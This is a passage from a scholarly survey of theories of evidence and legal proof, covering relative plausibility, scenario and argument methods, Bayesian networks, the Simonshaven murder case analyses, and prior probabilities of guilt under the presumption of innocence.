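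Pardo objects to two ways a probabilist could interpret the probabilities. If they are objective facts that courts must discover, he considers the project an "epistemic fantasy". If they are whatever a juror happens to believe, then no verdict is unreasonable, however weak the evidence, which he calls an "epistemic nightmare". In practice, American judges overturn some verdicts and let others stand without calculating anything.

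Many legal probabilists would choose neither option. They require degrees of belief to be based on the evidence, so they can criticise a juror who is 90% sure for no good reason. They may not be able to say whether the right figure is 60% or 70%, but Allen and Pardo cannot measure how much better one explanation is than another either. *Common problems of plausibility and probabilism* (Wittlin, 2019) makes this point against them.

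Allen has also questioned whether a probability threshold reduces mistakes. Suppose jurors put the probability of the plaintiff's claim at 0.6 in each of 100 cases, and so find for all 100 plaintiffs. If 60 of the claims are true, the jurors make 40 mistakes, fewer than if they had found for every defendant. But if only 30 are true, they make 70 mistakes. The threshold reduces mistakes only if the jurors' probabilities roughly match how often such claims are true. Allen is right about this, but relative plausibility has a similar problem, since choosing the better explanation reduces mistakes only if better explanations are usually true.

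Pardo makes a related argument against Laudan, who wanted a criminal standard precise enough to produce a chosen ratio of wrongful acquittals to wrongful convictions, such as eight to one. If judges could tell exactly whether the evidence met such a standard, juries would have almost nothing left to decide. If judges could not tell, it is unclear how the legal system could produce the chosen ratio. Pardo's argument is convincing against an exact ratio, but a less precise threshold might still make jurors more careful about convicting.

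Trials also do not look much like calculations. The engineer's lawyer argues that the valve slipped, not that the florist's claim has a probability of 0.45. Allen and Pardo see this as evidence that legal proof is a comparison of explanations. The way lawyers argue supports their description of trials, but it doesn't show that jurors who have heard the explanations should avoid thinking about how probable they are.

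Finally, a probability threshold gives strange results when a claim has several elements, which is called the conjunction problem. American jurors must find each element more likely than not. Suppose a claim has two independent elements and the plaintiff proves each to a probability of 0.7. She wins, but the probability that both elements are true is 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49, so the court has accepted a claim that is more likely false than true. The court could apply the threshold to the whole claim instead, but then claims with more elements would be harder to prove. With three independent and equally probable elements, each would need a probability of about 0.8.

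Allen and Pardo compare whole explanations, which avoids multiplying the probabilities of the elements. The florist's and the engineer's explanations both have several parts that might be false. Schwartz and Sober, in *What is Relative Plausibility?*, deny that comparing explanations avoids the conjunction problem. One reason for doubt is that a defendant wins if any element is false. If jurors add up all the ways an element could be false, as they may when a party argues in the alternative, the defendant in the example is ahead by 0.51 to 0.49. He falls behind only if he must rely on one specific explanation.

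### What "plausible" means

Critics also complain that Allen and Pardo never define plausibility precisely. Schwartz and Sober find at least three interpretations of the theory. Allen and Pardo might accept probabilities but reject the threshold of one half. They might apply probabilities to whole claims but not to elements, and would then need to explain how that is coherent. Or plausibility might not be a kind of probability and follow its own rules.

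The choice between these interpretations can affect who wins. Suppose the florist's explanation has a probability of 0.4, the engineer's has 0.3, and unidentified causes account for the remaining 0.3. The florist wins if the jury only has to compare the two explanations, but she loses if her whole claim needs a probability above one half.

A real case raises the same difficulty. Ho (2019), in *How plausible is the relative plausibility theory of proof?*, questions whether legal proof is comparative. In *The Popi M*, the trial judge accepted an unseen submarine as the cause of the sinking after rejecting wear and tear, and the House of Lords reversed him. If his task had been to choose the better of the two explanations, his decision would be hard to fault. Allen and Pardo could reply that "some unknown cause" was a third explanation, which favoured the insurers. But an unknown cause explains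 almost nothing about the sinking, so a court that prefers it must be judging that the list of proposed causes is probably incomplete. Simplicity and coverage do not help much with that judgement.

In their reply to the commentaries, Allen and Pardo explained the theory in more detail but offered no formula for plausibility. They doubted that there would ever be "a well-organized science" of how people decide that one explanation is better than another, although people do it all the time. Kolflaath is fairly sympathetic on this point. He considers the basic idea simple and intuitive, because an explanation just answers a "why" question, such as why the cold room began to warm up on Friday evening.

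People can recognise a good explanation without defining one. That is a reasonable defence if the theory only describes what jurors do. It is less helpful to two jurors who disagree because one prefers a simple explanation and the other prefers one that covers more of the evidence. They can use the theory's terms to describe their disagreement, but it gives them no way to resolve it. The story model's certainty principles had the same gap.

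### Whether the theory describes or prescribes

Allen and Pardo describe their task as empirical. They want the best explanation of how the American legal system structures proof at trial. Muffato (2021), in *Strong, Weak, or Apparent Naturalization?*, agrees with most of Allen's criticisms of rival theories but doubts that Allen's own theory is empirical. Allen has not collected a representative sample of court documents and verdicts, or interviewed judges and jurors, as a social scientist would. Muffato thinks Allen mostly works as a legal scholar does, interpreting statutes, precedents and jury instructions and clarifying the concepts in them.

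The theory's main empirical support is the story model, and Muffato thinks this is too little support for such an ambitious project. He cites Simon's objection that the model is of limited use in disputes about patents or the quality of a product, where there may be hardly any story to tell. Allen and Pardo can partly answer this, because they distinguish explanations from stories. The florist's explanation, for example, is about a valve and doesn't require anyone to have a motive. But the more their explanations differ from stories, the less Pennington and Hastie's experiments can support the theory. Muffato adds that even if jurors do compare explanations, we would need separate evidence to show that the legal rules are best understood in the same way.

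He also thinks Allen has changed his aims. In 2001, Allen and Brian Leiter used "naturalized epistemology", an approach that ties the theory of knowledge to the sciences, to ask which legal practices are good at producing knowledge. In his later *Naturalized Epistemology and the Law of Evidence Revisited*, Allen uses the term for inquiries into "how the human mind engages with its environment". This definition only requires describing how people think, not judging legal practices.

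Allen and Pardo had already answered similar complaints in 2019. They argued that focusing more narrowly on empirical legal research would be of limited use because legal proof involves so many different people and kinds of cases. Muffato replies that the critics were not asking for a law that predicts individual verdicts. He points out that human behaviour is also extremely complicated, yet biologists still build a general picture of it from detailed research in several fields.

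Muffato's criticism weakens some of Allen's claims more than others. According to Schachtman Law, Allen and Alex Stein claimed to demonstrate that fact-finders decide cases "predominantly" by relative plausibility. That claim is about how often something happens, so it needs data. Legal materials can support a claim about the best reading of the preponderance standard, but even there, Nance (2019), in *The limitations of relative plausibility theory*, finds defects, which he considers more serious when Allen and Pardo apply the theory to burdens of proof.

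Kolflaath hopes to turn the theory into advice for fact-finders. He likes its simplicity, because advice has to be natural enough for people to follow. But he would recommend a criterion only if it helps fact-finders reach the truth, and it's not obvious that all of Allen and Pardo's criteria do. An explanation that contradicts itself must be false, so checking for consistency is clearly useful. Simplicity is less reliable, since the florist's flowers might have died because of both a faulty valve and an open door. A dishonest witness can also improve the coverage of a false explanation by inventing details to fit the evidence.

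*Decision theory relative plausibility and the criminal standard* treats relative plausibility as an account of how the legal system works, not of how people should make decisions under uncertainty. On that reading, the theory and legal probabilism could both be right. But Allen and Pardo cannot completely avoid questions about good reasoning, because they also use their description to argue that courts cannot do what probabilists ask.

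Pardo accepts that philosophers may criticise existing practices, but he objects that they often misdescribe those practices first. Laudan wanted the standard of proof alone to determine how errors are allocated. He would have kept the jury system but abolished every other rule that systematically favours one side. In the United States, many of those rules are constitutional rights of criminal defendants.

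## Theories that combine scenarios, arguments and probabilities

Pennington and Hastie's experiments with story order suggest that a good storyteller can mislead a fact-finder who compares explanations. Three Dutch researchers in psychology and law, Willem Wagenaar, Peter van Koppen and Hans Crombag, studied criminal cases and concluded that professional judges, too, often preferred a good story with little evidence to a poor story with more. In *Anchored Narratives* (1993), they proposed keeping the story but testing it part by part. Later researchers have combined scenarios with arguments, with Bayesian networks, or with both.

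### Anchored narratives

A judge who follows this theory first asks whether the prosecution's scenario is a good one, with a central action and a scene that makes the action understandable. The judge then asks what supports each important part of the scenario. The answer should be an item of evidence and a generalisation, a rule of thumb about the world that connects the evidence to the claim. In the theatre case, the evidence that Dana was in the corridor is the usher's testimony, and the generalisation is that witnesses usually report honestly what they saw.

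An anchor of this kind is only as safe as its generalisation. Nobody can be in two places at once, so a reliable recording of Dana in another town would be a very safe anchor for an alibi. Witnesses under oath usually tell the truth, but there are many exceptions, so the judge has to consider whether this witness is one of them.

Suppose the prosecutor adds that Dana hid the cash box among the costumes and came back for it on Saturday. This fills a gap, so under the story model a juror would probably find the scenario more convincing. But if nobody saw her on Saturday and the police found no trace of the box among the costumes, the new part has no anchor, and the judge should give it no credit.

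*A Scenario Approach to the Simonshaven Case* (van Koppen and Mackor, 2019) restates the theory and treats each answer as a smaller scenario that can be questioned in turn. If a prosecutor relies on blood on a suspect's clothes, the court can ask whether the police seized the right clothes, whether the stains came from those clothes, and whether the DNA expert really is an expert. These questions could go on forever, but in practice they stop when everyone accepts an answer, when nobody has the knowledge or imagination to challenge it, or when the data needed to check it don't exist. Of these, only general agreement gives the court some reason to believe the answer, and even then both sides may share a mistaken assumption.

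Dutch courts, which must give written reasons, increasingly discuss scenarios. Van Koppen and Mackor found that 19 of 1,880 published criminal decisions (1.0%) did so in 2005, and 673 of 8,708 (7.7%) in 2018. Judges have adopted the vocabulary, but the count doesn't measure how often they check the anchors.

### The Simonshaven case

Researchers have compared several of these methods on a single Dutch criminal case. *Editors' Review and Introduction* (Prakken, Bex and Mackor, 2020) presents six analyses of it from an issue of *Topics in Cognitive Science*.

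On the evening of 11 August 2009, Jenny Lourens died in a wood near Simonshaven, a village close to Rotterdam. Somebody had hit her repeatedly on the head with a heavy object and squeezed her neck. She had gone to the wood with her husband, Ed, although they had separated a few months earlier. Ed told the police that a man had jumped out of the bushes and attacked them, and that when he got up from the ground, she was lying beside him. He repeated this account in two early interviews and then refused to answer questions.

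*Case study document Simonshaven*, by Bex, Jellema and colleagues, presents the court rulings in English. The rulings describe a circumstantial case against Ed. Relatives said he had threatened to kill Jenny if she left him, and that he had owned a pistol and cartridges like the two found at the scene. Her blood had spattered his shoe. There was gunshot residue on his hands and on her skull, and the appeal court thought the killer had probably beaten her with a gun. Ed phoned his daughter-in-law four times, starting at 20:20, but never called the emergency number, and he didn't stop a passing car until about 21:00. Three cigarette ends with his DNA lay close to the body. His own wounds were small, and nobody had taken the couple's jewellery.

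A trial court convicted him of manslaughter in 2012. The prosecutor had dismissed his account by saying he "might just as well have told Martians did it".

Then the police investigated another man, Perry Sultan, for violent attacks in the area. They found a map in his house with crosses on it, one of them in the wood where Jenny died. A search there turned up a man-made pit that could have been a hiding place, and an accomplice said that Perry hid in such pits. Ed appealed, and the appeal court considered the whole case again. It found nothing that placed Perry at the scene. His phone had not connected to any mast nearby that evening, his DNA did not match the traces there, and the court thought he didn't fit Ed's description of the attacker. The court convicted Ed again.

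### Bex's hybrid theory

In the theory of anchored narratives, a scenario explains the evidence. People also reason in the other direction, from what a witness said to what happened, and van Koppen and Mackor accept that this sometimes seems more natural. Bex (2019), in *The Hybrid Theory of Stories and Arguments Applied to the Simonshaven Case*, allows reasoning in both directions. A scenario, which he calls a story, is a series of causally connected events in chronological order. An argument goes from evidence to a conclusion through generalisations, and it can support or attack any part of a scenario.

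One argument can also attack another. A rebuttal is an argument for the opposite conclusion. An undercutter gives a reason why a generalisation doesn't hold in this instance, for example that the witness stood too far away to see. Bex calls an argument "justified" if no argument attacks it or if every argument that attacks it is overruled, "overruled" if a justified argument attacks it, and "defensible" if the dispute is a tie.

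The dispute over a parked car in the Simonshaven case is a small example. Ed and Jenny had arrived by about 19:00. Ed said that they took a walk of about an hour and that the man attacked them on the way back. But four witnesses testified that they had seen a dark Mercedes like Ed's in the car park, with people in it, at various times between about 19:30 and 20:15. From their testimony one can infer that there were people in the car, and then that they were Ed and Jenny, which contradicts Ed's scenario.

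The defence attacked the witnesses' reliability. When the trial judges visited the site, they could not tell from the road whether anyone was in a parked car. But the witnesses had made detailed and consistent statements soon after the crime, so the arguments about reliability were tied. The appeal court pointed out that the trial judges had stood in a different place from the witnesses, at a different time of day and in different light. Nobody attacked this argument, so it broke the tie in the witnesses' favour.

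| Argument | Status before the appeal court's point | Status afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Ed and Jenny were at their car | Defensible | Justified |
| The witnesses are unreliable | Defensible | Overruled |
| The witnesses are reliable | Defensible | Justified |
| The trial judges stood elsewhere, in different light | Not yet made | Justified |

"Justified" here means only that no counterargument to the argument remains undefeated. The appeal court's point removes one reason to doubt the witnesses, but it doesn't show that they had a clear view. A lawyer could also attack the step from "a car like Ed's" to "Ed and Jenny", since the defence had mentioned that couples were known to park there.

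Once the status of the arguments is clear, Bex compares whole scenarios, using criteria much like those of the story model. To find missing parts, he checks each scenario against a typical pattern for events of that kind. If the attacker was a robber, Ed's account lacks a motive, stolen valuables, and any description of how the man overpowered him. If the attacker was a mad killer, only the motive is missing, but such killers are rare. Bex turns these criteria into critical questions, such as "Have alternative stories been sufficiently considered?" A party that fails to answer one weakens its position.

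Bex acknowledges that counting items of evidence would be crude, because one strong DNA match can outweigh several vague witnesses, but he doesn't try to calculate by how much. *Taking the dialectical stance in reasoning with evidence and proof* (Bex and Walton, 2019) presents the approach as compatible with Allen and Pardo's relative plausibility, with arguments added. When two jurors disagree about how good an explanation is, the arguments help them find the exact inference in dispute, but the jurors still have no measure of how much that inference should affect the verdict.

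### Bayesian networks built from scenarios

A Bayesian network can measure this, but somebody first has to decide which variables to include. In *Modeling Crime Scenarios in a Bayesian Network*, Charlotte Vlek, Henry Prakken and colleagues use scenarios to guide the choice. Each scenario gets its own variable, with an arrow to every event in the scenario. If the scenario is true, all its events happened, but some of them may have happened even if it is false. The builder connects the evidence to the events and adds a constraint so that two rival scenarios can't both be true.

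The builder starts with a bare outline and adds detail where the evidence requires it. Vlek, Prakken and colleagues call this unfolding in *Unfolding Crime Scenarios with Variations*. "Dana took the box" might unfold into her unlocking the office, picking up the box and carrying it out. If it is unclear whether she used her own key or somebody else's, the builder can include both as variations of one scenario.

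An invented example shows what the scenario variable does. In one version of the prosecution's scenario, Dana's creditor was threatening her, so she went into the office that night and took the box. This scenario has a prior probability of 0.05. If it is false, there is a 0.3 chance that the creditor was threatening her and, independently, a 0.1 chance that she went into the office. A camera recording then shows her going in. The probability of the scenario rises from 0.05 to about 0.34. The probability that her creditor was threatening her also rises, from about 0.34 to 0.54, although nobody has produced any evidence about the creditor.

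This is how the network represents coherence, and it is reasonable if the events belong together. But it could bring back the problem that anchoring was meant to solve, since part of the scenario becomes more believable without any evidence of its own. One safeguard is the scenario's prior probability. A detailed scenario can't be more probable than a vaguer one that includes it, so the builder should lower the prior when adding details that might be false.

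Vlek and her colleagues recommend using the network to compare scenarios rather than to calculate an absolute probability of guilt. They tried the method on a real case (*Building Bayesian Networks for Legal Evidence with Narratives*). They also developed a way to explain a finished network to a judge in terms of scenarios (*A method for explaining Bayesian networks for legal evidence with scenarios*, 2016).

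In a student thesis, de Groot applied the approach to the case of a former employee of the Dutch Ministry of Defence convicted of corruption. Typical patterns for scenarios helped her decide how the parts of the case fitted together, but she had difficulty merging different scenarios and finding accurate priors. Van Leeuwen, Verbrugge and colleagues point out in *Building a Stronger Case* that such networks can also leave out a legal step. A high probability that Dana carried off the box does not establish a high probability of theft, because theft also requires intent. They propose adding the legal classification of the facts to the network.

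### Verheij's case models

Bart Verheij, who works on artificial intelligence and law, wanted a method that works with or without numbers. In his *Analyzing the Simonshaven Case With and Without Probabilities* (2019), the analyst lists the possible combinations of events and evidence, which Verheij calls cases, and ranks them. The ranking may come from probabilities, but it doesn't have to.

With the figures from the first version of the theatre case (ten key-holders, and the paint on Dana's sleeve), there are four combinations:

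| Combination | Probability | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| No paint, and another key-holder took the box | 0.891 | 1 |
| Paint, and Dana took the box | 0.090 | 2 |
| No paint, and Dana took the box | 0.010 | 3 |
| Paint, and another key-holder took the box | 0.009 | 4 |

Verheij calls an argument coherent if its premises and conclusion are true together in at least one combination, as they are in "there is paint on Dana's sleeve, so she took the box". An argument is presumptively valid if its conclusion is true in the highest-ranked combination that fits the premises. The paint argument meets this test, because a guilty Dana with paint on her sleeve ranks above an innocent Dana with paint on hers. It is not conclusive, because that would require the conclusion to be true in every combination that fits the premises, and an innocent Dana might also have paint on her sleeve.

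These answers depend only on the ranking, so a juror who can't say whether a probability is 0.09 or 0.05 may still be able to use the model. Because the ranking also corresponds to some set of probabilities, Verheij argues that the method prevents errors in probabilistic reasoning. But a ranking doesn't show how far apart two combinations are. If the last probability in the table were 0.089 instead of 0.009, the argument would still be presumptively valid, even though Dana would be barely more likely than not to be guilty.

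Verheij defines proof beyond reasonable doubt in a similar way, so it matters which combinations the analyst lists. An analyst who leaves out a rival scenario because it seems too far-fetched has already decided that it raises no reasonable doubt.

### Six analyses of Simonshaven

The editors asked every contributor the same four questions, about subjectivity, naturalness, errors in the court's reasoning, and legal constraints such as the burden of proof. The contributors reached quite different conclusions about Ed.

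| Analysis | Method | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Fenton and colleagues | Bayesian network | 74% probability of guilt, too low to convict |
| Dahlman | Bayes' theorem, with dependent evidence grouped | Guilt not proved beyond reasonable doubt |
| Prakken | Arguments and counterarguments | No verdict, but a list of disputes that affect it |
| Van Koppen and Mackor | Scenarios | No overall verdict, but serious criticism of the courts |
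| Bex | Scenarios and arguments | Guilt is the best scenario, with some disputes unsettled |
| Verheij | Case model | Guilt is beyond reasonable doubt on the appeal court's reasoning |

Fenton, Neil and colleagues (2018) built the network in *Analyzing the Simonshaven Case using Bayesian Networks* from their reusable idioms and left out some of the evidence. Their main result was a 74% probability of guilt, below the 95% they took as the threshold for conviction. When they varied their estimates, the probability generally stayed below 95%. The exact threshold makes little difference to the main result, because few people would convict anyone of manslaughter on a probability of 74%.

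Christian Dahlman, a Swedish legal scholar, used a simpler calculation that a judge might be able to follow. He either estimated the strength of each item of evidence given the others, or treated items that depended on each other as a single item. He believed the courts had made three mistakes: treating two hypotheses as the only possibilities, ignoring connections between items of evidence, and ignoring how probable the evidence would be if Ed were innocent.

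Dahlman's conclusion depended heavily on his prior. Fenton and colleagues based their prior on Ed's opportunity to commit the crime, a method that Dahlman had helped to develop but did not use here. Prakken and colleagues think that if he had used it, the probability of guilt he calculated might well have been above his threshold for conviction. So with a different prior, the same analysis of the same evidence could have produced the opposite verdict.

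Prakken's *An Argumentation-Based Analysis of the Simonshaven Case* (2019) produces a list of points on which somebody must choose between conflicting arguments. This makes the disagreements clear, but Prakken acknowledges that it gives no good overview of the case and no systematic account of uncertainty. He also had to fill in many steps that the appeal court had left unstated.

Van Koppen and Mackor criticised the trial court for relying on the blood on Ed's shoe. In both the prosecution's scenario and Ed's, he was right beside Jenny while somebody beat her, so the presence of her blood does not help to choose between the two scenarios, though the precise position of the stains might. If Ed had said that a falling branch killed her, the blood could have been important. Van Koppen and Mackor also noted that the prosecution had not predicted the DNA of an unknown man on one of the cartridges,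 and had to add to its scenario that the man had touched the cartridge before the crime.

Bex identified more than fifty arguments and three main scenarios, in which the killer was Ed, an unknown man or Perry. The Ed scenario had the most evidence for it, the least against it and the fewest gaps. Bex thought the court's preference for it made sense, but he considered several disputes about Perry unsettled. Verheij's model reached the same conclusion as the appeal court, which is unsurprising because he set out to reconstruct that court's reasoning in his formal language.

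### The man in the bushes and the silent defendant

The analysts disagreed most clearly about Perry. Van Koppen and Mackor saw Ed's account as a risky prediction. He described a bizarre attack immediately after Jenny's death, when he had no evidence for it, and the police later found Perry, who had attacked people in much the same way in the same area. They argue that a scenario deserves more credit for predicting a surprising fact than for explaining it afterwards, and that the appeal court gave Ed too little credit. Bex agreed that Perry made Ed's account more plausible in general, but he thought the phone records, the lack of any trace of Perry in the pit, and the different physical description counted against it.

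These views are compatible up to a point. If such a killer was unlikely to be found unless Ed was telling the truth, the discovery should count strongly in Ed's favour. The phone records and lack of traces count against Perry's having been there that evening, and may cancel much of that effect. A probabilist would want to estimate the strength of both effects, while someone using the scenario or hybrid methods would weigh them by judgement.

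The analysts also described Perry's crimes differently. According to the editors, he had killed three other women. Van Koppen and Mackor mention two and say that he did not rob them. Bex writes that a court had convicted him of robbing and killing one woman, and that there were signs he had done the same to another. Ed and Jenny still had their valuables, so if Perry usually robbed his victims, he fits the attack on Jenny less well, and Ed's prediction looks less impressive.

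Another problem is Ed's silence. The appeal court treated his failure to explain the cigarettes, the gunshot residue and the forty-minute delay as support for its conclusion. Bex argues that because the case against Ed was strong and the alternatives were weak, he had acquired a "rational burden of proof" to answer the critical questions. This is a good description of how people argue, but defendants have a right to remain silent, and Ed might have been silent for reasons other than guilt. Van Koppen and Mackor noticed a similar difficulty in their own method. A defendant who uses his right to stay silent at first can't make a risky prediction, so he can't get credit for one.

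They also worried about evidence the police had failed to collect. Officers guarding the scene heard rustling in the bushes, and the appeal court said an animal might have caused it. Van Koppen and Mackor thought the police should have investigated properly and that Ed should not suffer because they hadn't, but admitted they did not know how to include this in their analysis.

### What one case can show

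Among the six results, two Bayesian methods favoured acquittal and two others favoured conviction. The analysts' different aims may explain this better than any difference between the methods. Bex and Verheij largely followed the appeal court's reasoning, whereas Fenton and colleagues and Dahlman made their own estimates. To separate the effects of aim and method, several teams would have to apply each method to the same case with the same aim.

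Nobody knows for certain who killed Jenny, so the exercise can't show which method finds the truth. The analysts worked from translated rulings and the lawyers' arguments rather than the complete file, and most had no expertise in the forensic evidence. They discussed drafts at shared workshops, so the analyses were not fully independent. Most also believed in the method they used, although Prakken wrote his analysis mainly for comparison. The editors say that this was not a controlled experiment and that it concerned how courts justify decisions, not how they should reach them.

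The exercise is better evidence of what each method leaves unclear. *Plausibility and Reasonable Doubt in the Simonshaven Case* (Di Bello, 2019) argues that neither Prakken's analysis nor van Koppen and Mackor's explains what makes a claim plausible, so neither gives a clear account of proof beyond reasonable doubt. Di Bello also found that both had difficulty representing the defence's argument on appeal. Meester, commenting on the Bayesian analyses, denied that a Bayesian analysis of a full case is feasible. Another commentator, Paul Roberts, thought the scenario approach might be more useful to investigators and lawyers preparing a case than at trial. That seems right, because the method's main strength is suggesting what else to look for.

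Researchers are still working on these problems. *Bayesian Modelling of Criminal Cases as a Whole* (Mackor, 2025) observes that the Bayesian model is becoming more common in criminal law, and uses Dutch rulings to examine whether it can guide judges in assessing a complete case. *Evaluating Methods for Scenario Reasoning using Bayesian Networks* (Van Leeuwen, Verheij and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of modelling scenarios, both when the scenarios cover every possibility and when they don't. In court they usually don't, and an overlooked suspect, like the burglar in the theatre case, can change the result.

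## Where a prior probability of guilt could come from under a presumption of innocence

Christian Dahlman's calculation in the Simonshaven case might have favoured a conviction if he had started from a different prior. The prior can matter this much even when the evidence is strong. The table shows the result for four priors when the evidence against a defendant has a combined likelihood ratio of 1,000.

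| Prior probability of guilt | Posterior probability of guilt |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.999 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.50 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.001 |
| 0 | 0 |

A juror using Bayes' theorem who starts with a zero probability of guilt can never convict, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero. So the presumption of innocence, the rule that a defendant counts as innocent until the prosecution proves otherwise, cannot mean starting from zero. Probabilists disagree about what the starting probability should be, and about whether the presumption concerns a probability at all.

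### Even odds

Posner (1999), an American appeals judge, suggested in *An Economic Approach to the Law of Evidence* that an unbiased fact-finder should ideally start from odds of 1 to 1 that the prosecutor or plaintiff has a good case. He did not think an open mind was enough, because any rational juror changes her estimate when she hears new evidence, but her starting point can still decide the verdict in a close case.

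Even odds make convictions easy, though they seem to favour neither side. If proof beyond reasonable doubt means a probability of 0.95, as several probabilists assume, the prosecution needs a likelihood ratio of only 19. The paint on Dana's sleeve, with a ratio of 90, would raise the probability of her guilt to 0.99 whether ten or a hundred people had keys to the office.

In *A presumption of innocence, not of even odds*, Friedman, who also supports Bayesian analysis, calls Posner's starting point arbitrary. It gives a claim even odds of being true just because somebody has made it, yet nobody would give even odds to the claim that it literally rained cats and dogs yesterday. The result also depends on how one divides the possibilities. Suppose an urn contains red, powder-blue and royal-blue balls in unknown proportions. The probability of drawing a red ball is one half if the options are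 red and blue, but one third if the two blues count separately. Similarly, Dana's prior is one half if the options are "Dana" and "somebody else", but one tenth if each key-holder is a separate option.

Friedman also considers even odds incompatible with the presumption of innocence. If jurors may not hold the accusation against a defendant, they should start out thinking him no more likely to be guilty than anyone else, which suggests a very low prior. But "very low" could mean one in a thousand or one in a million. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1,000 would raise the first to about an even chance of guilt, but the second to only about one in a thousand.

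### The conviction rate

One could instead base the prior on statistics about defendants. Van Leeuwen, Verheij and colleagues, in *Evaluating Methods for Setting a Prior Probability of Guilt* (2023), report that 90% of Dutch criminal cases in 2021 ended in a conviction before any appeal. With a prior of 0.9, a likelihood ratio of just over 2 is enough to raise the probability of guilt to 0.95. They reject this prior as inconsistent with the presumption of innocence.

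A court that used the conviction rate as its prior would be holding the charge itself against the defendant. It would also count the evidence behind the charge twice, which worried Tribe. And the conviction rate doesn't measure what proportion of defendants are guilty. If judges relied on it, they would convict on weaker evidence, and the rate would rise even though no more of the defendants were guilty.

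The statistic is still informative, and anyone betting on the guilt of a randomly chosen defendant would be foolish to ignore it. Courts that set it aside do so because they think using it is unfair.

### Counting the people who could have done it

The statistician Dennis Lindley and others proposed a prior of 1/N, where N is the number of people who could have committed the crime. Dana got her prior of one tenth this way. This method does not use the accusation and gives every possible culprit the same starting probability, but somebody has to choose N. For the bloodstain that matches 5% of people, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers a town of 10,000. If anyone there could have left the stain, a match raises the probability that the defendant left it to only about 0.2%, compared with 17% in a pool of 100 suspects.

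*Prior Probability and the Presumption of Innocence*, the abstract of a talk, describes two objections to a prior of 1/N, where N is the number of people who could have committed the crime. Courts rarely know enough about what might have happened to determine N reliably. Defendants in different places would also start from different priors, although a fair trial requires courts to treat them equally. For example, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10,000 would give a probability of guilt of 0.95 in a village where N is 500, but 0.02 in a city where N is 500,000.

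The objection about equality is weaker than it looks, because the same evidence leaves many more alternative culprits in a city than in a village. If equal treatment means that no defendant should face more than a certain risk of wrongful conviction, the city prosecutor should need stronger evidence. The objection that N is uncertain is harder to answer, because the possible culprits in a village include visitors as well as residents.

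### The opportunity prior

In *The Opportunity Prior*, Fenton, Lagnado and colleagues (2019) try to base N on facts about where people were. Suppose a man attacks somebody in a park at nine o'clock, and a camera films the suspect ten minutes later at a petrol station ten minutes' walk away. The suspect could have been in the park at nine, but so could anyone else who was within ten minutes' walk of it during those ten minutes. The analyst estimates how many such people there were, say 500, and how many of them were in the park, say four.

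The suspect then has a probability of 4/500 of having been in the park and, if he was there, a probability of 1/4 of being the attacker. Multiplying the two gives a prior of 1/500. Keeping the steps separate helps when new evidence concerns only his location. His probability of guilt rises to 1/4 if a reliable witness places him in the park, and falls to zero if he proves he was elsewhere.

The method applies when somebody has definitely committed a crime and the dispute is about who did it. It would not help in Sally Clark's case, where the question was whether there had been any crime. It also uses some of the evidence to set the prior. A suspect filmed close to the scene soon after the crime is in a smaller group of people who could have done it, so he gets a higher prior, and the court must not count the film against him again.

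### The same prior for every defendant

Dahlman and Kolflaath (2024), in *Presumed Prior, Contextual Prior, and Bizarre Consequences*, defend giving every defendant the same prior, such as 1 in 100, so a court would not have to decide whether the relevant area was a street, a district or a county. They accept that this number is detached from what the fact-finder believes, but consider it the least problematic solution so far.

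They were replying to Ronald Meester and Lonneke Stevens, who imagined a Dutch suspect who had no alibi and whose DNA partially matched, with a likelihood ratio of 2,000. A prior of 1 in 100 makes his probability of guilt 95.3%. But about 8,500 of the 17 million people in the Netherlands would match, and the same calculation would justify convicting any of them who had no alibi. With a prior of 1 in 17 million, each matching person's probability of guilt is about 0.012%.

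Dahlman and Kolflaath answer that the lower prior has the same defect, because 9,000 matching people at 0.012% each add up to 106%. That excess comes from rounding, since 8,500 people at 0.01176% add up to almost exactly 100%. In a second example, they get 127% for two matching men, but only by using the Dutch population for one man's prior and the European population for the other's. This shows that courts might use populations inconsistently, not that a prior based on population must be inconsistent.

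Their legal argument is better. If either X or Y must have committed a crime in a locked room, the law presumes X innocent at X's trial and Y innocent at Y's trial. Nobody combines the two presumptions and concludes that neither did it. They argue that probabilities from different trials likewise shouldn't be combined. The impossible total is then harmless, but the 95.3% no longer measures how likely the court is to be right. If the police had picked one of the 8,500 matching people at random, he would almost certainly be innocent.

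### A simulated theft

Van Leeuwen and colleagues compared several of these priors in a computer simulation of 200 people moving between eight shops. In each of 1,000 runs, a thief stole a wallet. The researchers calculated the probability of guilt for the thief, for the innocent person nearest the theft, and for a randomly chosen innocent person. The evidence was whether cameras had filmed the suspect at the scene, whether the suspect had the wallet at the end, and whether anyone had caught the suspect stealing it.

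| Outcome in 1,000 runs | Opportunity prior | Fixed prior of 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Thief's probability of guilt above 0.95 | 489 | 13 |
| Innocent bystander's probability at least 0.95 | 2 | 0 |

The random innocent person's probability of guilt never rose above 0.05 with the opportunity prior. A prior of 1 in 200, based on the whole population, gave results similar to those from the fixed prior.

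The fixed prior did badly partly because the evidence was weak. Raising a prior of 1 in 100 to 0.95 takes a likelihood ratio of about 1,900. Having the wallet and appearing on camera at the scene gave a combined ratio of only about 240, so the thief's probability of guilt could reach 0.95 only if someone caught him red-handed. With stronger evidence, the gap between the priors would shrink. The opportunity prior also benefited from the researchers knowing exactly where everyone had been, an advantage it would lack in a real case. Even so, it put two innocent people above the threshold for conviction, both of them closest to the crime.

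### The presumption of innocence as a rule about proof

In *Why Presuming Innocence is Not a Bayesian Prior* (2013), the philosopher Larry Laudan argues that the search for a prior probability rests on a misunderstanding, because the presumption of innocence concerns what the prosecution has proved, not what jurors believe about the defendant. People can't make themselves firmly believe that a stranger is innocent when they have no evidence about him, but at the start of a trial they can easily accept that they have seen no proof of his guilt.

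Laudan points out that an acquittal means only that the prosecution has not proved its case, not that the defendant is innocent. The jury instruction in *US v. Walker* (1988) was to presume innocence throughout the deliberations until satisfied that the government had proved guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. If this instruction were about what jurors believe, they would have to remain convinced of the defendant's innocence while the evidence against him grew, and then suddenly change their minds. It makes sense as a rule about proof, because the government has not proved guilt until its proof is complete. Laudan takes the presumption to mean that jurors should ignore officials' belief that the defendant is guilty, even though about 80% of those who go to trial are convicted.

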